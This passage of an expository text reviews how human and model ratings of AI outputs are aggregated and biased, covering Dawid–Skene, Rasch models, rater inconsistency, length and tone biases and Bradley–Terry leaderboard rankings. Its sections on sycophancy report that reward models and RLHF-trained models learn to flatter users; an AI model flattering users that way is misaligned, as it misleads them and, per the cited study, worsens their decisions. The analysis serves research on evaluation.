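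Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to a harder task, in which crowd workers chose the dictionary sense of a word as used in a sentence. They collected 20 to 25 labels for most sentences. Trained annotators had labelled sentences for the same 45 words, and their Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of the words. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of the crowd-labelled sentences a label with an estimated probability above 0.99. Each final label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents from the trained annotators. Low agreement between a few people therefore doesn't rule out good labels from many. However, the estimated probabilities are probably too high, because the model treats raters' errors on a sentence as independent, when a confusing sentence can mislead several raters at once.

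### When raters share a mistake

The Dawid–Skene algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the raters' labels, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true category is fixed. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time and half the outputs are unsafe. If their errors are independent, a unanimous label is right 99.9% of the time. But if all three mislabel the same 10% of outputs, every label is unanimous and only 90% are right. Because the raters never disagree, the algorithm would estimate that none of them makes mistakes and assign every label a probability of 100%. Adding more raters who make the same errors would not change this.

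*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a less extreme example, in which two of three judges tend to vote together and the third tends to vote against them. For one combination of votes, a method that assumes independence gives a label a probability of 0.968, even though it uses every judge's exact error rates. The correct probability is 0.038. That combination occurs only about once in 400 items, so the example shows how wrong a single probability can be but doesn't show how often the method fails.

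Their experiments give a better idea of how much accuracy is typically lost by assuming that judges err independently. Six language models judged whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. A weighted vote that assumed independence was right 82%, 72% and 61% of the time on the three tasks, respectively. A method that also estimated which judges tended to vote together was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time. These judges were not people, but human raters can share mistakes too, for instance when a confident style impresses them.

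Modelling dependence between raters helps when their shared errors leave a pattern in the votes. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking existing labels, allows for two explanations of agreement as new judgements arrive, that the label is right or that the raters share a bias. Some extensions of Dawid–Skene also estimate how difficult each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the annotator's ability and the item. But when all the raters make the same mistake, only evidence from outside the group can reveal it.

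### Severity and use of the scale

Dawid–Skene treats labels as unordered categories. For scores on a scale, psychometricians more often use the many-facet Rasch model, which adds the rater to the Rasch model for test questions. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use,

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

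The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ on criterion $i$. $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. If an average rater is equally likely to give a 5 or a 6, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 6 over the 5 27% of the time.

The thresholds $\tau_{jk}$ describe how the rater uses the scale. If they lie far apart, quality has to rise a lot before the rater moves up a point, so most scores stay near the middle. Psychometricians call this centrality. If the thresholds are close together, a small change in quality can move the rater from a low score to a high one.

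The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' work overlaps. Suppose one group of raters scores the first half of the outputs and another group scores the second half. If the second half gets lower scores, the outputs may be worse or the raters may be harsher, and the data can't show which. Even with full overlap, the model measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters, so if all of them are too lenient, the severity estimates won't reflect it.

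Standard versions also assume that a rater's severity stays constant across outputs and over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews extensions that relax assumptions like this. Rasch purists object to adding parameters until the model fits. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that they keep the model as it is and treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept.

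### OpenAI's summarization ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data from a 2020 study in which OpenAI trained language models to write summaries that people preferred. Fifteen raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 sources of summaries: 17 model configurations, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

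At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. Weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. These figures are low partly because of the problem with rare categories, since most raters gave a 7 very often and seldom used the bottom of the scale. On accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

Some raters were consistently lenient and others severe, while rater 10 stood out for staying near the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the models. By average rating, T5, which was trained on example summaries, came first, followed by another model trained on examples and then one of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two human-feedback models took the top two places, ahead of T5 and even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish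 conclude that the raw ranking misrepresents the models because some had more lenient raters than others.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Many summaries had only one rater, so separating their quality from the rater's severity depends on indirect links through other summaries. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of every article they read, so their general severity should have largely cancelled out of the ranking, as a judge's leniency does when the same judge grades both systems. Something else must explain much of the change. Raters may have been harsher on some models than on others. Severity estimates for the same rater did vary from model to model, although some came from small samples.

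Part of the new ranking may also come from how the Rasch model was fitted. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted it separately to each source of summaries, because a joint version that included the source as a facet could not produce stable estimates. Separate fits do not by themselves put all the sources on a common scale. The work is best read as a proof of concept, which is how they describe it. It shows that the choice between raw and adjusted scores can change which model looks best, but not that the adjusted ranking is correct.

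Estimates of each rater's errors are more immediately useful for managing raters than an agreement statistic is. A supervisor who learns that rater 10 avoids both ends of the scale can review that person's work and retrain them, whereas a kappa of 0.47 doesn't show which raters need attention.

### One truth or several

Both models assume that each output has one true category or one level of quality. Chew and colleagues examine this assumption. They begin with a single truth and split a rater's error into parts:

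$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label of item $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of the item's difficulty, which can mislead any rater. The term $\rho_i$ is rater $i$'s stable tendency, perhaps from expertise or strictness, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary error on occasion $t$, such as a slip from tiredness. For categorical labels, the sum determines the probability of a correct label. Since $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$ both belong to the item, separating them requires an independent definition of the correct label.

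They then let the truth differ between people in a second model, which replaces $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s own stable reading of the item. Two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive and each stick to their own answer every time they are asked. At least one of them must be wrong under the first model, but both can be right under the second.

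Chew and colleagues tested these ideas on VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

If each item is assumed to have one true label, an error is a label that differs from the consensus, and the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. If each annotator is assumed to have their own true label, an error is a label that the annotator later rejected, and the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators apparently stood by their answers on the items where they disagreed with each other. The first result follows partly from the definition of ambiguity, because an item counted as ambiguous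 if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it.

To test whether the task has one truth or several, a model of the reviews treats the log-odds that a reviewer accepts an answer as the sum of effects for the item, the person who gave the answer, the reviewer, and the pairing of those two people. If there is one truth and some items are hard, most of the variation in acceptance should come from the items. If people hold different but stable views, more of it should come from the people and from pairs who consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning.

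| Source of variation in acceptance | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.08 |
| Item | 0.97 |
| Pairing of annotator and reviewer | 0.48 |
| Annotator who gave the answer | 0.13 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several truths than one, but the evidence is mixed. Items mattered nearly as much as reviewers, and a reviewer who accepts fewer answers may be stricter rather than hold a different view of the language. The pairing effect is the most direct sign of different views, but in four of the 16 pairings people reviewed their own answers, so the effect may partly reflect a tendency to approve one's own work. Four annotators are also too few to estimate differences between people precisely. Chew and colleagues describe the test as evidence for label variation, not proof of it, and note that two people may agree because they share a shortcut.

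Their estimate of momentary error is even weaker, because nobody labelled the same item twice from scratch. The two "trials" were the same label scored in two ways, once considering its explanation and once ignoring it.

### Whether to remove disagreement or keep it

The traditional view is that disagreement between raters is noise, so evaluators should write clearer instructions, train the raters and combine their labels into the best estimate of the truth. This makes sense for questions whose answers don't depend on who is asked, such as whether a summary contradicts its article. For these questions, keeping every label would also keep the mistakes of people who misread the question or rushed through it for the money.

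Since about 2020, a growing number of researchers have argued for preserving disagreement between raters, using terms such as "perspectivism" and "human label variation". *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) summarises some of their work. Gordon and colleagues showed in 2021 that a majority label can hide whether a model made an error or matched one side of a dispute between people. Their later method, Jury Learning, trains a model on individual judgements instead of the majority's. The case for preserving disagreement is strongest in tasks such as detecting toxic language, where people's ratings vary with their identity, age and beliefs. Dawid–Skene handles such data badly. If a fifth of the raters consistently find a kind of remark offensive and the rest do not, the algorithm will treat that fifth as inaccurate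 and discount their labels.

Disagreement can also be informative without reflecting different viewpoints. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, used a dataset in which crowd workers chose a connecting word, such as "because", to show how two sentences were related. A model that learned each worker's habits predicted an individual's label correctly 84% of the time with five broad categories, but only 44% of the time with 17 finer ones. Part of the drop came from the harder task, since the accuracy of a model that predicted the same label for everyone also fell, from 44% to 28%. But a model trained on the share of workers who chose each label predicted the spread of labels across the 17 categories better than the model that learned individual habits. Yung and colleagues attribute this to workers' inconsistency on demanding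 cases. The spread of labels shows that a passage is ambiguous, even if it reveals little about how a particular worker will interpret it.

How to treat disagreement between raters depends on its source and on what the labels are for. Momentary error is noise whatever the labels are for. Disagreement caused by a difficult item is a reason to fix the instructions if the question has one answer, but it is worth recording if the text really has two readings. Stable differences between raters should be corrected when the raters stand in for an expert. When the raters stand in for the public, the group should be made more representative instead.

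Evaluators can postpone some of these decisions by storing every label with the rater's ID, because they can compute a majority later but can't recover the individual votes from it. They can also ask some raters to label the same items again after a delay, because they can't tell a settled opinion from a slip with only one label per person.

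## Systematic biases in human ratings and comparisons

Asking a rater the same question twice can help distinguish a mistake from a stable opinion, but it can't show whether that opinion reflects the quality of the response. Raters also react to length, tone, the order in which they read two responses and the form they fill in. When these reactions push most raters in the same direction, they also bias the average rating.

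### How the format shapes the answer

Each rater must decide what the numbers on a rating scale mean, so some raters score more severely than others. Many-facet Rasch models adjust for these differences. Another bias, the halo effect, appears when people rate several qualities of the same response. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by Thorndike and describes it as the influence of an overall impression on ratings of separate qualities. For example, a rater who enjoys reading a summary may rate it highly for accuracy without checking.

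The halo effect is hard to measure because good responses are often good in several ways at once. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), human reviewers' scores for different qualities of AI-written feedback tended to be correlated, while a language model's scores for the same qualities were mostly unrelated. The reviewers may have shown a halo effect, or the model may have missed real connections. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, tried to remove real differences in ability statistically. The remaining correlations between qualities for the same human raters were 0 to 0.26 when the raters were analyzed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when they were analyzed jointly with model judges. Halo estimates from studies that used different methods are therefore not comparable.

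Pairwise choice avoids differences in rater severity, because a strict rater is strict about both responses. However, one response has to come first, and the order may affect the choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In AI evaluation, position effects are better documented for model judges than for people, so their size in human comparisons is uncertain.

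Forcing raters to choose, with no option to call two responses equal, adds to these biases. A rater with no preference must still pick one, and may do so based on position or length. Suppose raters have no preference on a fifth of pairs and pick the longer response in three quarters of those. Longer responses will then win 55% of all comparisons even if they are no better on average.

Ratings and choices can also contradict each other. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose option A over option B and yet give B the higher number. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of feedback on AI responses and found that the two disagreed about 60% of the time. These disagreements included cases where two responses had equal ratings but one won the comparison, as well as outright reversals. Raters also gave denser responses higher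 scores, but favoured accuracy when they compared two responses directly. Models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when the evaluation used comparisons, but not when it used ratings.

A rubric replaces a rater's overall impression with specific criteria, which leaves less room for a halo effect. However, any mistake in the criteria becomes a bias that every rater shares. For example, if a rubric gives a mark for each point covered, every rater will score long responses highly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which the same model judges were an average of 27% more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

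### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

More raters can't correct a shared bias, just as more runs could not correct the judge that scored three points too high. If $n$ raters share a bias $B$ and their individual deviations are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance between their average score $\bar{X}$ and the correct value $C$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar{X} - C)^2] = B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

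Suppose raters share a bias of 3 points on a 100-point scale, and their individual deviations have a standard deviation of 15. With 25 raters, the squared bias and the variance of the average rating both equal 9. With 2,500 raters, the variance falls to 0.09, but the squared bias is still 9.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. For example, each rater might independently have a 55% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good responses.

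| Raters | Chance that the majority chooses the longer response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

If many raters each lean slightly toward the same answer, their majority vote will almost certainly favor it. Evaluators who keep the vote shares can at least see that the result was 55 to 45, which the majority label alone doesn't show.

### Length, tone, flattery and jargon

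In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed language models to write in more or less assertive styles, then compared the errors that crowd workers reported with those that more careful annotators found. The crowd workers missed more factual errors when the response sounded assertive, so tone can bias raters even when their only task is to look for errors. Crowd workers also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores.

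In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. They may have been biased toward length, or the longer responses may have contained more useful information. To tell which, a researcher has to change the length of a response and keep everything else the same.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness affect reward models, which developers train on human preferences to predict which responses people will like. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of machine rewriting should affect both versions. Three people judged each pair and could call it a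 tie.

The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those testing list formatting, which people also liked. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and human preference averaged −0.12, so people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the average for a strong reward model was +0.36.

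The 39.4% includes some human error. If each person has a 70% chance of voting for the response that most people would prefer, a majority of three will pick the other one 22% of the time, and in those cases even a perfect reward model would conflict with the majority. The scoring rule also counts a pair as a human vote against the exaggerated version unless a majority preferred that version, so ties can look like conflicts. These problems make the exact rate uncertain, but they can't easily explain why the two correlations have opposite signs.

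The people in this experiment chose the flattering version only about half the time, which seems to contradict other evidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, in which people rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or did not. In the other, participants read a response to an imagined conflict and rated it from the point of view of the person asking.

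The likely explanation is that people respond more to flattery when it is directed at them. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged replies to other people's questions, and the flattery was often crude, such as praise for asking about exercise. If so, users rating their own conversations are more prone to this bias than paid raters. The higher ratings also did not reflect better advice. After talking to the flattering model, participants were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

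Raters' beliefs about a model also affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models after reading a description that was accurate, too generous or too modest. Before using the model, people who had read a generous description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read a modest one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people used, not on the description. Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, but this goes too far for sites that hide the models' names until after the vote.

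Raters' beliefs can affect direct choices as well. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that what people were told about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who trusts the car's driving will prefer the short road and one who doesn't will prefer the long one, although both watched the same behaviour.

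### How training on feedback amplifies a bias

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Training the reward model on human votes and then training the language model can each enlarge a bias in those votes.

A reward model usually treats the log-odds that people prefer one response to another as the difference between the two responses' rewards. If people choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, the difference is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. In the standard formulation, the best policy for the language model is

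$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. The odds of the flattering response are multiplied by $e^{\beta \times 0.20}$. If $\beta$ is 10 and the model originally gave the two responses equally often, it will now give the flattering one 88% of the time.

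This calculation assumes that the responses are otherwise equal. In practice, flattering responses may also be less accurate, and the raters may have noticed. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training is weak, flattery increases only if flattering responses have a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. The increase is also very small if the original model almost never flatters.

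Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training examples to find the source of reward models' preferences. When only one of two responses used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Lists may accompany better content in ordinary data, but a reward model can learn to reward the list itself. As a remedy, the researchers added training examples in which the response that exaggerated a feature was the worse one. This reduced the models' disagreement with the majority of human raters from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on jargon and vagueness. For list formatting and flattery, disagreement rose by about four points or slightly more because the training overcorrected.

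A reward model can have biases that it did not learn from raters' labels, such as a preference for length. Wu trained reward models on preference labels after randomly swapping some of them. Swapping half the labels removed all information about what people preferred, yet the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Ordinary checks may not reveal the damage from bad labels, since swapping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

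### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference, because people will answer a question even if they have no opinion about it. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Philip Converse (1964) found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Other ratings express real preferences, but these depend on what the rater happens to notice at the time.

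Ghafouri and colleagues tested how consistently people rate similar items, using two datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

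These counts include many differences that are not errors. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses. In the others, the rater may have thought one response was better. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts were not equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt in each to get a higher harm score. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from raters who correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score. The 15-point threshold is also low, at about one standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, about a third would exceed it.

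The strongest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and assigned it to one of four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
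| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how common they are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They don't report how many identical items got similar scores, and they acknowledge that the sample can't give a base rate. The categories are also interpretations. All 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, fell into the first category, largely because the coding rule treated a real preference about a greeting as implausible. Careless use of the scale could explain some of these cases equally well. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which may mean that the rater left the answer at the midpoint.

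Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so the study compared prompts that made the same request in different words. Three of the seven pairs fit this description.

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
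| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Only the reactor prompts show a bias, since their average scores differed by 15 points. One rater gave one prompt 100 and the other 0. For the app prompts, many people's scores changed a lot, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so the changes could be random error. No one rated the same prompt twice, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent. One reactor prompt is about rapidly increasing reactivity and the other is about maximising power output, and a careful rater could judge one more dangerous than the other.

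In a follow-up survey of 15 participants, two (about 13%) gave clearly different scores to reworded items.

### The 13-point gap and the 18.6% of verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the overall result. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

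Raters whose ratios were in the lower half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the rest. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The paper concludes that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive and is not merely noise.

This ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it does not measure whether people contradict themselves. A theme can contain both mild and severe requests, and a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher ratio than one who scores everything in the theme between 90 and 100. Strict raters may therefore look consistent because their scores cluster near the top of the scale. Dividing by the rater's usual variance only partly corrects for this. Even if the ratio did measure inconsistency, the gap would not show which group's scores were closer to the truth.

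The paper also reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters shifts the average by 13.2 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves' averages. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

The last headline result in PluriHarms is that filtering out less consistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with using all raters, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The 17 flips from filtering are 11% of the 150 prompts, while the published 18.6% is close to the two counts added together, 28 out of 150. The paper also does not compare filtering with removing half the raters at random, which would flip some close verdicts too.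 The results show that the choice of raters matters for borderline prompts, but not how much of this is due to inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections, including that better statistical models of noise could account for these problems. They reply that a response with no opinion behind it should be discarded, while a preference that depends on wording still contains some information, so one noise model can't treat both correctly. Another objection is that errors average out in large datasets, and they answer that systematic errors don't. That is true of any shared bias, but their evidence that such a bias exists is mainly the reactor prompts and the 13-point gap.

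Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and it varied with content and wording. But passing a few checks doesn't prove attention throughout a long task, and attention may also vary with content, since a bored rater would probably be least careful with greetings. The researchers also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so developers can't solve the problem by screening out certain groups.

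Human feedback may become less important as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, although it is still central to safety training. Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

### Fatigue and working conditions

Raters often work for hours, and some read disturbing material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress may change what people prefer. A distressed rater might favour responses that offer immediate emotional support. If a fraction $f$ of ratings come from distressed raters, and distress raises their chance of preferring such a response by $\delta$, the overall chance rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the increase is three percentage points.

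These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Reports of psychological strain come mostly from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive posts, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses. The paper contains predictions and a plan for testing them, but no data on raters.

Researchers have measured some signs of fatigue in other kinds of labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. The trend was clear for only two of the three, and longer runs could also come from a change in the texts. How much fatigue affects accuracy is even less certain. *Improving annotator selection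 in Active Learning* (2025), which simulated tired annotators, found no usable estimate in the sources it reviewed, so it assumed one.

Fatigue can add random noise to comparisons, bias them, or both. If tired people choose at random, their votes pull every comparison towards 50–50, which hides real differences without favouring long or confident responses. But if they skim and pick whatever looks thorough, they favour longer responses. An evaluator can check for this bias by randomising task order and testing whether the preference for longer responses grows during a session.

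### Designs that detect bias

Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor check, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and then justify each choice. On 200 occasions, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many defended the response they had rejected. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so this is partly a failure of memory, and it does not mean that the original choices were arbitrary.

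Changing one condition at a time is more informative.

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Answers that change when nothing else does | Any bias that recurs each time |
| Swapped order | A preference for the first or second position | Biases that move with the response, such as a preference for length |
| Reworded items | Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt or instructions | Misreadings that survive the new wording |
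| Matched pairs | The pull of one feature, such as jargon | Features that nobody thought to vary |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't remember their first answer. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters. If a rater gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeated items, the standard error of that rate is about nine percentage points.

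Swapping the order lets the evaluator estimate the position effect and remove it from the average. If people choose response A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, A would win about 60% of the time without a position effect. An evaluator who always showed A first would report 70%. An "equal" option makes individual answers easier to interpret. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested model judges with swapped orders and distinguishes a judge that reverses its choice from one that answers "equal" in both orders. The same distinction applies to people.

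Tests that swap the order of responses or reword questions need a baseline of items repeated without changes. If raters change their choice on 25% of swapped pairs but also on 20% of pairs shown twice in the same order, position does not explain most of the changes. Reworded questions must also keep the same meaning. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are different questions, so different answers to them would not indicate bias.

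Matched pairs give the most direct evidence of how length, tone, flattery and jargon affect ratings, but changing one feature of a response often changes another. For example, a longer version may add a useful detail, and a more confident version may omit a necessary warning. The evaluator should have someone check that both versions make the same claims.

A rater can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answers in every order and wording, and raters who lack the expertise to notice a factual error will miss it in both versions of a matched pair. To detect such failures, evaluators need responses whose errors they already know. They could write each response in a confident and a hesitant version to measure how many errors raters miss and how much of that is due to tone.

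## How preference votes become model rankings

Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for chat models, ranks models using votes from visitors, who choose between two unnamed models or call a tie. It has no list of known errors to check responses against. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became the company LMArena and took its present name in January 2026, by which time it had more than 5 million monthly users. Each vote compares only two models, so ranking hundreds of them requires a statistical model.

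### The Bradley–Terry model

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a test question. Reward models usually rely on the same formula.

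A program fits the statistical model by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, which amounts to a logistic regression. With these scores, each AI model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases. The predicted odds of A beating C are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance, even if no votes compare A and C directly.

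Only differences between scores matter, so Arena can choose the scale. It multiplies the scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adds a constant. The predicted win rate for a given gap in points is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

| Rating gap | Predicted win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 45 points | 56.4% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

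A statistically clear lead can therefore be small. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking software, comes with an example based on votes that LMArena released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and a 95% interval from 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier version of the same model came second with 1,098 points and an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. The intervals don't overlap, but a 26-point gap means the leader would win only about 54% of votes between the two.

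Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of that model's interval. Among the ten models in the *Arena-Rank* example, the second-placed model's spread runs from second to sixth.

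### One quality scale and interchangeable voters

The formula assumes that a single number describes each model's quality, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must be the favourite against C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the formula therefore can't represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Cycles can arise even if every voter is consistent, a result known as Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score and predict a 50% win rate for every pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the same idea to explain cycles in one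 language model's choices, which it treats as a mixture of several consistent orderings. How often cycles should occur depends on the mix of voters. In a simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings of three responses produced a cycle.

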